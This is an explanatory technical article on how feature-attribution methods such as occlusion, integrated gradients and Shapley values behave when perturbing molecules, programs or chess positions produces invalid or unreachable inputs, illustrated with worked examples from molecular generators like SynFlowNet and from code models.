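# Invalid perturbations and baselines in attributing structured generative outputs

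## What is being explained when a model builds its output step by step?

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to something a model computed. Researchers developed many of them on image classifiers, which take a fixed picture and return a label. Other models produce structured objects, such as molecules, computer programs, or moves in a game. These objects must follow rules, and most ways of deleting or fading out part of one break those rules. The resulting score describes the model's response to an invalid object and may tell us little about valid ones.

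A model that designs drug-like molecules can build them step by step. Starting from nothing, it picks a purchasable compound, applies a reaction to it, perhaps joins on a second compound, and eventually takes an action called Stop. A chemist might ask why it stopped there and not one reaction later. *SynFlowNet* (Cretu, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that uses 105 reaction templates and, in most of its experiments, a catalogue of 10,000 compounds. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) later addressed the chemist's question for this system by scoring the atoms of the finished molecule. People ask similar questions about classifiers, but Stop is only the last of several decisions, so the explanation could be an atom, a reaction two steps back or a starting material. It is also unclear what the molecule would be without one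 of its atoms.

### States, actions and probabilities

The vocabulary for such builders comes from reinforcement learning. The *state* is whatever has been built so far, and an *action* is one change to it. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that gives each action a probability in a given state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from the start to the finished object. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes molecule building in these terms: the state is a graph of atoms and bonds that begins as a single carbon atom, and each action either adds a bond, to a new atom or between two existing ones, or ends the process. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (bin Javaid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) splits a step into as many as three decisions: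 what to do (stop, add an atom, or start a bond from an existing atom), where to attach, and what bond order to use. SynFlowNet takes larger steps, since one of its reactions can add a whole compound at once.

A code model fits the same description. Suppose the prompt contains a comment asking for the average of a list, followed by the line `def mean(xs):`, and the model continues with `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`. The state is all the text so far. Each action appends one token, which is a word or a piece of one, and a token that ends the text corresponds to Stop.

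In each state the network first gives every action an unbounded score, its *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses an example in which four actions with logits of 1.0 each receive a probability of 0.25. If a molecule builder instead gives Stop a logit of 2, "add carbon" 1 and "add oxygen" 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change to the molecule then raises only the carbon logit, from 1 to 2, the probability of Stop drops to 0.47 even though its own logit is unchanged.

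Attributing the *raw logit* of Stop, the score before any normalisation, shows that the change had no effect, while attributing the probability of Stop shows a large effect. Both results are correct because they describe different numbers. The *explained quantity* is the number whose value an attribution divides up. For a step-by-step builder, candidates include a logit, a log-probability, the probability of a whole trajectory, or a property of the finished object, such as its predicted binding to a protein. Many builders also apply a *mask*, a rule outside the network that sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero, which adds further candidates.

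SynFlowNet is a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, a type of model introduced by Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. A GFlowNet builds an object through a sequence of actions and learns to produce each finished object $x$ with a probability proportional to a reward $R(x)$. If only three molecules were possible, with rewards 1, 1 and 2, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would produce them 25, 25 and 50 per cent of the time, whereas a policy trained purely to maximise reward would learn to produce only the third. *Trajectory balance* (2022) compares this process to water flowing through pipes. The flow into each state equals the flow out of it, and the amount that leaves the network at each finished object equals that object's reward. The policy takes each action with a probability equal to that action's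 share of the flow out of the current state.

This gives the chemist's question an unusually exact form. The flow that leaves through Stop equals the reward of the molecule as it stands. It follows from the equations of Bengio and colleagues that, under perfect training,

$$\pi(\text{Stop} \mid s) = \frac{R(x)}{F(s)}$$

where $F(s)$ is the total flow through the state: $R(x)$ plus everything that flows on towards molecules still to be built. Let the reward be 2. If the continuations carry a flow of 2, the model stops half the time; if they carry 6, it stops a quarter of the time, although the molecule and its reward are the same. So an atom can favour stopping because it makes the molecule better, or because it closes off good ways of going on. A score for the probability of Stop lumps these two together, and a chemist would probably want them apart. Real networks satisfy the equation only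 approximately.

### Three families of attribution

*Gradient saliency* measures how fast the explained quantity changes when each number in the input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies it to image classifiers to map the pixels that count towards a given class. The method takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network scores every pixel, but the gradient reflects only how the function behaves very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this is a problem with a simple function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though the output depends on nothing else.

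*Occlusion*, also known as ablation, removes a part and runs the model again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers portions of a picture and records how the classifier's output changes. If hiding the dog's head makes "dog" much less likely, the head mattered. The method needs no access to the network's internals, but it requires one run per part. The obvious equivalent is to delete an atom from a molecule or a token from a program.

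Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients*, which adds up the gradients as the input changes gradually from a *baseline* to its actual value. The baseline is a reference input that stands for "nothing there". The resulting scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. In the flat function above, with a baseline of 0, $x$ receives the full credit of 1. They used a black image as the baseline for pictures, all-zero word vectors for text, and, for a network that predicts the activity of molecules, zeros for all the numbers describing atoms and pairs of atoms.

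On a classifier, these methods make three assumptions that are easy to overlook because they usually hold well enough: the input stays fixed while the model runs, there is a single output to explain, and there is some harmless way to remove part of the input. For example, a picture of a dog with a grey square over its ear is still a picture. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that the last assumption is weaker for text. They wrote that an all-zero vector is not a valid input to a text network, although a black image is a valid input to an image network. They still used the zero vector, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is a sensible limit of unimportance.

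"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also applied its method, which assumes a single output, to a translation system. It attributed the probability of each output token separately to the words of the source sentence and found, for instance, that most of the probability of the German "und" was attributed to the English "and". This treats a sequence of outputs as a series of separate classifications. The German words already generated receive no attribution, although they also influence the choice of the next word.

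### What gets the score

When a model builds its output step by step, as in the translation example, an attribution can assign scores to the input, the partially built output, or the earlier decisions. People often choose among these without noticing, but scores for one cannot be converted into scores for another.

Scores on the *input or prompt* are the closest to the classifier case. A user might ask, for example, whether the word "average" in the comment led the code model to write `/ len(xs)`. Some molecule builders also take an input, such as the system of bin Javaid and colleagues, which decorates a fixed core structure. SynFlowNet starts from an empty graph, so the chemist has no input to score. The line between input and partial object is partly a matter of convention, since the core structure becomes the builder's first state and the prompt sits in the same text as the code that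 follows it.

An attribution can score *parts of the partial object*, such as the atoms present when the model chose Stop, or the tokens `sum(xs)` when the model wrote the division sign. The state is held fixed, as a classifier's input would be, and each attribution explains one decision.

Scores on *earlier generation steps* apply to the model's decisions, such as choosing a particular reaction at step two. These steps don't correspond one-to-one with parts of the molecule. A single SynFlowNet reaction can add many atoms, while closing a ring in an atom-by-atom builder adds a bond but no atom. Bengio and colleagues also stress that many different sequences of actions lead to the same molecule, so the step that adds a given atom depends on the sequence.

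The choice of what to hold fixed matters even more. You et al. designed their policy to depend only on the current graph, whereas some earlier graph generators also used the full construction history. With such a policy, if the molecule is held fixed, the steps that led to it have no influence on Stop, and each scores exactly zero. The second reaction matters only because a different one would have led to a different molecule. Measuring that effect requires choosing a different reaction and letting the model continue building from there.

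A code model writes tokens in the order they appear, so each token corresponds to one step. Explaining a part of the finished code is still different from explaining the step that produced it. Deleting `return` from the finished line and keeping the rest tests a part, and leaves a function that returns nothing. Replacing `return` with `total` during generation tests a step. The model might then continue with a loop, and could well write `/ len(xs)` again three lines later.

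### Four levels of validity

Whichever target one chooses, most methods compare the actual object with an altered one, which requires deciding whether the altered one is valid. "Valid" can refer to at least four different checks. For each check, the table gives an example that fails it. SMILES, in the first row, is a common way of writing molecules as text.

| Level | What it requires | A failure in chemistry | A failure in code |
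| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-formed | The notation can be read | `CC(O`, a SMILES string with an open bracket | `return sum(xs` |
| Meaningful | Valence or type rules hold | A neutral carbon atom with five single bonds | `return sum(xs) / "two"` |
| Reachable | The generator's permitted actions lead there | A boronic acid, for a builder with no boron in its list of atoms | `numpy.mean(xs)`, for a generator restricted to built-in functions |
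| Plausible | It resembles what people make or write | A chain of eight oxygen atoms | `return sum(xs) / len(xs) + 0 * len("zebra")` |

The rows do not nest, so a level need not include the ones above it. The boron case comes from the builder of bin Javaid and colleagues, whose 23 atom types cover carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus, sulphur and four halogens, but not boron. This builder can therefore never produce boronic acids, although they obey valence and are plausible, being everyday laboratory reagents. Conversely, the permitted actions can produce the oxygen chain, and it passes the valence check, but no chemist would expect it to be stable enough to store. The same paper separates validity from plausibility, using a mask to enforce valence and pretraining on about 1.5 million known molecules to steer the policy towards realistic ones. Its description of every output as "chemically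 valid by construction" refers to valence.

Requiring molecules to be reachable can exclude many of them. Cretu and colleagues estimated that a generator that joins molecular fragments freely explores a space roughly ten orders of magnitude larger than the one SynFlowNet can reach with its reactions. They also found that reversing a reaction on paper can give a molecule that cannot be traced back to purchasable compounds by reversing further reactions. Such a molecule may be chemically valid, but no forward trajectory of the model passes through it. Models that build molecules atom by atom or fragment by fragment do not have this problem, because removing pieces one at a time always leads back to the empty graph.

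The two running examples differ in how their unfinished outputs can be checked. You et al. preferred graphs to text partly because a partial molecular graph is still a substructure whose valences can be checked, while a partial SMILES string often means nothing. A partial program has the same problem. The text `return sum(xs) /` does not parse, but the code model passes through that state on its way to a correct function. A parser is therefore a sensible check for a finished program but a poor one for an intermediate state, where a better test is whether some continuation would parse.

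Even a reachable state can be rare in training. Bin Javaid and colleagues pretrain their builder on molecules decomposed in one fixed order, with every ring closed as soon as its last atom is in place, although the permitted actions allow other orders. Removing an atom from the middle of that sequence can therefore leave a partial molecule that passes the valence check and that the builder could in principle have assembled, but that its network has rarely processed.

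## Why does deleting a part break the object, and when does it matter?

One can delete an atom from a molecule by removing it and its bonds from the graph, or by leaving it in place and setting the numbers that describe it to zero. The two operations break different things, and some of the damage shows up only under particular checks.

### Molecules

Diethyl ether is a chain of two carbons, an oxygen and two more carbons, or `CCOCC` in SMILES. Removing the oxygen leaves two unconnected pieces, yet every remaining atom still obeys valence. *MoFlow* (2020), which describes a generator that outputs a whole molecular graph at once, limits the total order of each atom's bonds. For atom $i$, the limit is

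$$\sum_{j} o_{ij} \le V_i + q_i$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the order of the bond between atoms $i$ and $j$ (1 for single, 2 for double, 3 for triple, 0 for none), $V_i$ is the usual valence of the element, and $q_i$ is the atom's formal charge. The rule only sets a ceiling, because chemists assume that hydrogens fill any spare bonds. Deleting an atom lowers its neighbours' sums, so it can't push them over the ceiling. With hydrogens added, each leftover piece is ethane, a perfectly good molecule. The trouble is that there are now two of them.

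MoFlow's repair procedure keeps only the largest connected piece. Applying it after deleting the oxygen would also remove one ethane, so the oxygen's score would measure the loss of three of the five non-hydrogen atoms.

Whether deleting an atom from a ring leaves a valid molecule can depend on how the program records the bonds. Benzene is a ring of six carbons whose bonds are all alike, somewhere between single and double. Chemists call such a ring aromatic, and many programs give its bonds their own type. Deleting one carbon then leaves an open chain of five carbons with four aromatic bonds. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2018) point out in *Junction Tree Variational Autoencoder for Molecular Graph Generation* that an aromatic bond is invalid unless the whole ring is present. But if the program records benzene as alternating single and double bonds, the same deletion leaves penta-1,3-diene,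 an ordinary compound, once hydrogens fill the gaps.

Setting an atom's numbers to zero has a subtler effect. Most neural networks for graphs use *message passing*, in which atoms repeatedly send vectors to their neighbours. In the encoder of Jin and colleagues, the message from atom $u$ to atom $v$ is

$$\nu_{uv} = \tau\Big(W_1 x_u + W_2 x_{uv} + \sum_{w \in N(u)\setminus v} W_3\,\nu_{wu}\Big)$$

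where $x_u$ describes the atom, $x_{uv}$ describes the bond, the sum collects messages from the atom's other neighbours, and $\tau$ replaces negative values with zero. Setting $x_u$ to zero removes only the first term. The network receives an atom of no element that still has its bonds and still relays messages from one side of the molecule to the other. The resulting score tells us how much it matters that the atom is oxygen, and leaves out how much it matters that something is there.

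Removing the atom completely also has side effects. This encoder averages its atom vectors to represent the molecule, so each atom in diethyl ether has a weight of 1/5 before the deletion and 1/4 after. The output can therefore change partly because the remaining atoms have more weight. The atom descriptions also include valence, and the neighbours' entries will be out of date unless someone recomputes them.

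### Code and chess

Programs are even less tolerant of deletion. The statement `if (b < a) { b = 78; }` has 12 tokens: `if`, `(`, `b`, `<`, `a`, `)`, `{`, `b`, `=`, `78`, `;` and `}`. Deleting any one of them leaves text that does not parse as Java.

| Token deleted | Why the rest fails |
| --- | --- |
| `if` | A comparison in brackets runs straight into a block |
| `(` or `)` | The other bracket has no partner |
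| `b` or `a` in the comparison | `<` has nothing on one side |
| `<` | Two names stand side by side |
| `{` or `}` | The other brace has no partner |
| `b` before `=` | The assignment has no target |
| `=` | A name and a number stand side by side |
| `78` | The assignment has no value |
| `;` | Java requires it at the end of the assignment |

JavaScript would accept the version without the semicolon, so it's important to say which parser one used.

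The parts that can be deleted while leaving code that parses are units of grammar, and a single token is usually only part of one. Deleting `< a` from `if (b < a) { b = 78; }` leaves `if (b) { b = 78; }`, which parses. C accepts the result, but Java's type checker rejects it because `b` holds a number and a Java condition must be true or false. Deleting the six tokens `if (b < a)` leaves a block that always runs the assignment, and deleting only the two braces does not change what the program does.

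The obvious way to delete part of a chess position is to take a piece off the board. The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), defines a position as illegal if no series of legal moves could have produced it. Each side starts with a king and the rules forbid capturing it, so a board without one is illegal. Removing other pieces can also make a position illegal. Suppose it is White's turn and a black knight is blocking a white rook's attack on the black king. Without the knight, Black's last move would have left the king under attack, which the rules also forbid. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that scores pieces by removing them and skips any removal that makes the position illegal.

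### What happens to the broken object

Some software rejects a broken object outright. The model of Jin and colleagues first divides a molecule into rings and single bonds, called clusters, and arranges them in a tree. Its vocabulary for a standard dataset of 250,000 molecules contains 780 clusters. The two ethanes have no such tree because a tree can't span two unconnected pieces. In the opened benzene ring, each aromatic bond would have to be its own cluster, and a vocabulary drawn from real molecules is unlikely to include such a cluster. A code model that takes a syntax tree as input has the same problem whenever the parser fails.

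A rejection is at least visible, but it leaves the deleted part without a score. For the `if` statement, all 12 scores would be missing. On a chessboard, only the kings and perhaps a few other pieces lack scores, and a reader could easily mistake a missing score for a low one, which would be a serious error when the move is meant to trap the king.

Networks that take plain sequences of tokens return a number for any sequence, including a broken program. *Is Next Token Prediction Sufficient for GPT?* (2024) shuffled a few consecutive lines in working programs, which changed the logic or introduced serious bugs. It then compared programs by the similarity of the vectors that two families of code models, Code Llama and StarCoder, computed for them. The shuffled version tended to be closer to the original than a different, correct solution to the same problem was. The paper concludes that the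 models treat code largely as an unordered collection of keywords. For attribution, this means that a broken program need not produce an unusual output. The output might still be informative, since networks sometimes extrapolate sensibly, but we can't tell from the number alone whether the network did so.

An object that looks broken is not a problem if objects like it were common in training. *Autoencoding Undirected Molecular Graphs With Neural Networks* (2020) describes a model that learns by filling in hidden atoms from the surrounding graph. A blank atom with its bonds intact is a normal input for that model, as long as the attribution uses the same blank symbol as in training.

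Code models that write from left to right learn from unfinished text. Their training maximises

$$\sum_i \log P(c_i \mid c_0, \ldots, c_{i-1})$$

so each token $c_i$ serves in turn as the target, and everything before it serves as the input. The `if` statement has 11 unfinished beginnings, from `if` alone to everything except the final brace. None of them parses, and a single pass over the statement trains the model on all 11.

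One of the 12 deletions in the table, the removal of the final `}`, gives such a beginning. Removing the `{` can be harmless too. If the statement is inside a function, the text becomes `if (b < a) b = 78; }`, which looks like the end of a function whose author left out the `if` statement's optional braces. The model will probably continue as though the function were over, so the score is meaningful but applies to a different program from the one the user had in mind. By contrast, removing the `<` gives `if (b a) {`, which people rarely write except by mistake.

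### Reachability is the test for a step-by-step generator

Since parsers and chemistry toolkits judge finished products, the better question for a step-by-step generator is whether its permitted actions can lead to the altered object, in other words whether that object is a reachable state. Training explains why. In simplified form, the quantity that training minimises is

$$L = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s)$$

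where $d(s)$ is how often training visits state $s$ and $\ell(s)$ is the network's error there. If $d(s)$ is zero, the network can output anything at $s$ without penalty, and what it does output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. If $d(s)$ is large, training has shaped the output, whether or not $s$ is a finished object. Completeness doesn't appear in the formula.

How much the open chain with aromatic bonds matters depends on how the generator builds molecules. A generator that works atom by atom and has an aromatic bond type must form that chain before it can complete benzene. Jin and colleagues object to such intermediates because the model cannot check validity until the molecule is complete. In their comparison, an atom-by-atom generator produced valid molecules 89.2 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for their own model, which adds whole rings. For attribution, however,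 the atom-by-atom generator is easier to handle here, because the deletion leads to a state it has already processed, while the ring-by-ring model has never processed anything like it.

Deleting an atom can produce an invalid state even when the model builds molecules atom by atom. In the builder of You and colleagues, each new atom attaches to the existing graph, so the graph is always in one piece. Deleting the oxygen from diethyl ether splits the molecule in two, which leaves a state the builder can never reach, even though both halves obey valence.

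Deleting part of a molecule can leave a valid molecule that SynFlowNet cannot build. Every SynFlowNet state after the empty start is a whole molecule. Removing the last carbon from diethyl ether also gives a whole molecule, ethyl methyl ether (`CCOC`), but SynFlowNet can reach it only if its catalogue contains it or its reactions can make it. A standard chemistry toolkit would accept the altered molecule, even though the network may never have processed it or anything on the way to it.

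The test has two limits. First, softmax gives every token some probability, so a code model without a mask can in principle produce any text, including `if (b a) {`. Reachability is then a matter of degree, judged by how often similar text occurred in training. Second, the test applies only to the generator. If the quantity being explained is a finished molecule's predicted binding to a protein, the prediction may come from a separate network. That network has probably processed only complete molecules, so completeness does matter in that case.

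### True to the model or true to the data?

Not everyone agrees that an altered input has to be realistic. Researchers have argued about this mainly in connection with *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among the members of a team. In attribution, the team members are the features of the input, and $v(S)$ stands for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. A feature's score is the average change in $v$ when that feature becomes known, over all possible orders of revealing the features. Since a network needs a complete input, something has to stand in for the unknown features, and there are two main candidates:

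$$v_{\text{model}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{data}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The *interventional* version, on the left, draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones. The *conditional* version, on the right, draws only values that occur together with the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a choice between attributions that reflect how a particular model behaves and those that reflect the correlations in the data.

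Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version with an example of two features that always have the same value, only one of which affects the output. Brackets in code fit their example well. Suppose half of all programs contain a pair of brackets and half contain none, and that a model outputs 1 if there is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise. For a program with the pair, the values are:

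| Version | Neither known | Opening known | Closing known | Both known | Score of opening | Score of closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The model's output does not depend on the closing bracket, and only the interventional score reflects that. But computing that score requires running the model on text with a closing bracket and no opening one.

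Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a problem. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, and we can set them however we like, even to a combination that no real object has. On this view, if a network accepts an atom that belongs to no element, we can fairly test the network with one.

Their experiments support the view only for simple models. They used linear functions and took each feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional scores came closer to this value. But a linear function behaves the same way everywhere, so it can't go wrong on strange inputs as a neural network can. The argument also assumes that the function is defined for every combination of inputs, and a model that needs a syntax tree or a tree of clusters has no output for many of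 them.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for using realistic inputs. They show that many different functions agree everywhere on the *data manifold*, the region where real data lie, but differ elsewhere. The same can happen with a generator. Suppose it gives Stop a logit of 2 in the full state and 0.5 after an impossible deletion, so the deleted part scores 1.5. A second network could give the same logits in every reachable state but give Stop a logit of 3.5 after the impossible deletion. It would build the same molecules with the same probabilities, but the part would score −1.5.

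Frye and colleagues found the same effect in practice. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, but its interventional score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks stayed similar.

Another of their experiments is closer to structured objects because its features have to agree with one another. In normal examples, 20 features were all noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value, so a correct explanation should give those five the highest scores. The detector identified every outlier, but a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when there was almost no noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations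 were wrong far less often. The interventional method had mixed features from different examples, which created new outliers that the detector responded to.

Conditional scores also have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index, and conditional scores still attributed part of its predictions to the index because it correlates with features the model did use. The argument of Frye and colleagues also implies that two models that differ only on unrealistic inputs receive identical conditional explanations, so these scores can't show whether a code assistant misbehaves on malformed code.

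Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. In a model of loan defaults, changing an applicant's features in the order of their interventional scores lowered the predicted risk much faster than using the conditional order. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditional scores for a sparse linear model identified more of those genes than interventional scores did. The loan test somewhat favours interventional scores because it changes one feature at a time without adjusting the others, which is the kind of change those scores measure.

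That design is reasonable for loans, because an applicant can often change one thing without the others, but a chemist can't change a single aromatic bond and keep the rest of the ring as it was. So when people want to know what to change, the same reasoning favours interventional scores for a loan and valid alterations for a molecule. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes a related argument for realistic alterations based on *social alignment*, meaning that an explanation should convey what its readers take it to convey. A chemist who reads that an atom favours stopping will assume that the comparison was with another possible molecule.

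The case for using impossible inputs is also weaker for a step-by-step generator than for a classifier. After the first step, the generator's inputs are its own earlier outputs. If its permitted actions can never lead to some state, the network's response to that state has no effect on anything it builds, so even someone who cares only about the model has little reason to include it. A code model's prompt is different because it comes from outside the model. Programmers often ask for completions in the middle of an edit, when the surrounding code doesn't parse, so attributions that use broken prompts can describe how the model behaves in actual use.

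*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but restricts it to inputs on the data manifold. This can help when features are only correlated, but it doesn't help with the brackets, because the only valid text with a closing bracket also has an opening one. The restricted calculation therefore gives each bracket 1/4, as the conditional one does. When a rule requires two parts to appear together or not at all, no method that uses only valid objects can tell which of them the model relied on.

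*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice a catch-22 because interventional scores depend on unrealistic inputs, while conditional scores require another model of how the features relate. For molecules or code, that model would itself have to be a generator that can fill in the missing parts around the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists both versions and recommends the interventional one for debugging and the conditional one for measuring how well features predict an outcome in real data.

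Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by describing the input in terms of parts that vary independently, because the two versions then give the same scores. In the `if` statement, this means treating the brackets as one part, or treating the whole assignment `b = 78;` as one, since it can be removed without breaking the syntax. In a molecule, it might mean treating a whole ring as one part. The scores become coarser, because they no longer separate tokens or atoms that can't exist without each other.

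## What do integrated gradients measure when the path crosses impossible inputs?

Deleting part of a molecule or program changes it in a single step, whereas integrated gradients are computed along a gradual path from a baseline to the actual input. When the input consists of atoms or tokens, almost every point on that path is an input that cannot exist.

For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of the $i$-th number in the input as

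$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the explained quantity and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, along a straight line. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the number covers. The scores always satisfy

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

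a property that the paper calls *completeness*. In practice, a program averages the gradient over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5 per cent of the integral, although their translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the scores add up as they should, and to use more points if they don't.

### What counts as "nothing there"

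The line from a black image to a photograph passes through darker versions of the photograph, but atoms and tokens have no such in-between versions.

Networks for molecules usually describe an atom's element with a *one-hot vector*, which has a 1 in the position for that element and 0 everywhere else. With positions for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, an oxygen atom is (0, 0, 1). The path from a zero baseline starts at (0, 0, 0), which represents an atom of no element. Halfway along, the vector is (0, 0, 0.5), or half an oxygen atom, and every other atom in the molecule is also at half strength.

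A mean baseline uses the average description of many atoms instead. Averaged over diethyl ether alone, with its four carbons and one oxygen, it makes every atom four-fifths carbon and one-fifth oxygen. The scores then measure the effect of an atom's difference from the average, rather than the effect of its element. For a model that just counts oxygen atoms, a zero baseline gives the oxygen a score of 1 and each carbon a score of 0, while the mean baseline gives them 0.8 and −0.2. The mean-baseline scores add up to zero because five atoms that are each one-fifth oxygen already give a count of 1, the same as the real molecule.

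A code model looks up a vector for each token, its *embedding*, and the path runs between embeddings. Besides the zero vector, a common baseline is the padding token, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. For the statement `if (b < a) { b = 78; }`, this baseline is 12 padding tokens, so it keeps the statement's length. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that training never adjusts the padding embedding, so it could be close to some words and far from others by accident. Enguehard recommends the *mask token*, which some language models learn to replace with a suitable word. However, GPT-2 and similar models that write from left to right often have no mask token.

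As with occlusion by zeroing, the bonds stay in place, so the zero baseline for diethyl ether is a chain of five featureless atoms. A model that counts bonds would output 4 for both this chain and the real molecule, so every atom would score zero even though the output depends entirely on how the atoms connect. The baseline of Sundararajan and colleagues also covers pairs of atoms. In one molecule, bonded pairs accounted for 46 per cent of the prediction and other pairs for −3 per cent, so much of the prediction came from pair features that an atoms-only baseline would not have changed. But many message-passing networks also receive the bonds as a list of which atoms exchange messages, and fading out the bonds' features doesn't change that list. Guidotti and Puglioli (2026), in *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants*, found that attributions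 also vary between equivalent drawings of a molecule.

A step-by-step generator's actions can't reach any state on the path except the end point. The study of SynFlowNet by A S, Ranasinghe and Tam uses a zero or mean baseline and 64 steps, so at most one of the 64 gradients comes from a molecule that SynFlowNet could have built. If the generator masks actions according to the state, the mask may also change along the path.

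### A feature with no effect can still get a score

A small function shows how much this can matter. Suppose a network receives two yes-or-no features of a molecule: $x_A$ is 1 if the molecule contains a certain group of atoms, and $x_B$ is 1 if it has an extra methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens). The network computes

$$f(x_A, x_B) = x_A + 6\,x_A x_B (1 - x_B)$$

For every real molecule, $x_B$ is either 0 or 1, so either $x_B$ or $1 - x_B$ is zero and the second term vanishes. The output is then simply $x_A$:

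| | $x_B = 0$ | $x_B = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_A = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_A = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

A correct attribution for a molecule with both features should therefore give $x_A$ a score of 1 and $x_B$ a score of 0. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal $\alpha$, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_A} = 1 + 6x_B(1 - x_B) = 1 + 6\alpha - 6\alpha^2$$

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_B} = 6x_A(1 - 2x_B) = 6\alpha - 12\alpha^2$$

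Both features cover a distance of 1, so their scores are the integrals:

$$\mathrm{IG}_A = 1 + 3 - 2 = 2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IG}_B = 3 - 4 = -1$$

So the method doubles the credit for the group and gives the methyl group negative credit, though adding or removing the methyl group never changes the output. These two errors cancel, so the attributions still sum to 2 − 1 = 1, which equals $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$, and completeness holds.

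A rule from *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) gives the same result without an integral. When a term multiplies several features together, integrated gradients divide its value among them in proportion to their powers. Expanding $f$ gives $x_A + 6x_Ax_B - 6x_Ax_B^2$. The first term gives $x_A$ a score of 1, and the second gives each feature 3. In the last term, $x_B$ has a power of 2 and $x_A$ has a power of 1, so $x_B$ gets −4 and $x_A$ gets −2.

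Replacing 6 with −6 makes the attribution worse. $x_A$ then scores 0 and $x_B$ scores 1, so the feature that does nothing gets all the credit, even though the scores still add up to 1. Training can't determine which version the network learns, just as it couldn't distinguish the two generators that differed only after an impossible deletion.

The function doesn't violate the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues used to justify their method. One axiom requires a score of zero for any variable on which the function does not mathematically depend, but $f$ depends on $x_B$ at values such as 0.5. Another requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. The versions with 6 and −6 agree on every real molecule but differ in between, so they count as different functions under the axiom.

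The separate justification for using a straight line is symmetry, which requires that two interchangeable features with equal values get the same score. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that any path from baseline to input keeps completeness, but that other paths may lose symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they derive the method from other sets of axioms. Symmetry is reasonable to want, but it does not affect whether the points along the path are valid objects.

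In the example, a path that changes one feature at a time gives the right answer in either order. If $x_A$ changes first, while $x_B$ is 0, it gets a score of 1. When $x_B$ then changes, with $x_A$ at 1, the output rises to 2.5 and falls back to 1, so $x_B$ gets a score of 0. The path still crosses impossible points, but each feature's score equals the difference between the outputs for two real molecules.

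Using more steps doesn't help, because it only makes the calculation of the wrong integral more accurate. Enguehard's experiments, which used the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, are consistent with this. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 250 reduced the average gap in completeness from 0.304 to 0.055, but hardly changed the quality of the scores, as measured by hiding the highest-scoring words.

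### WOMBAT: molecular networks with known answers

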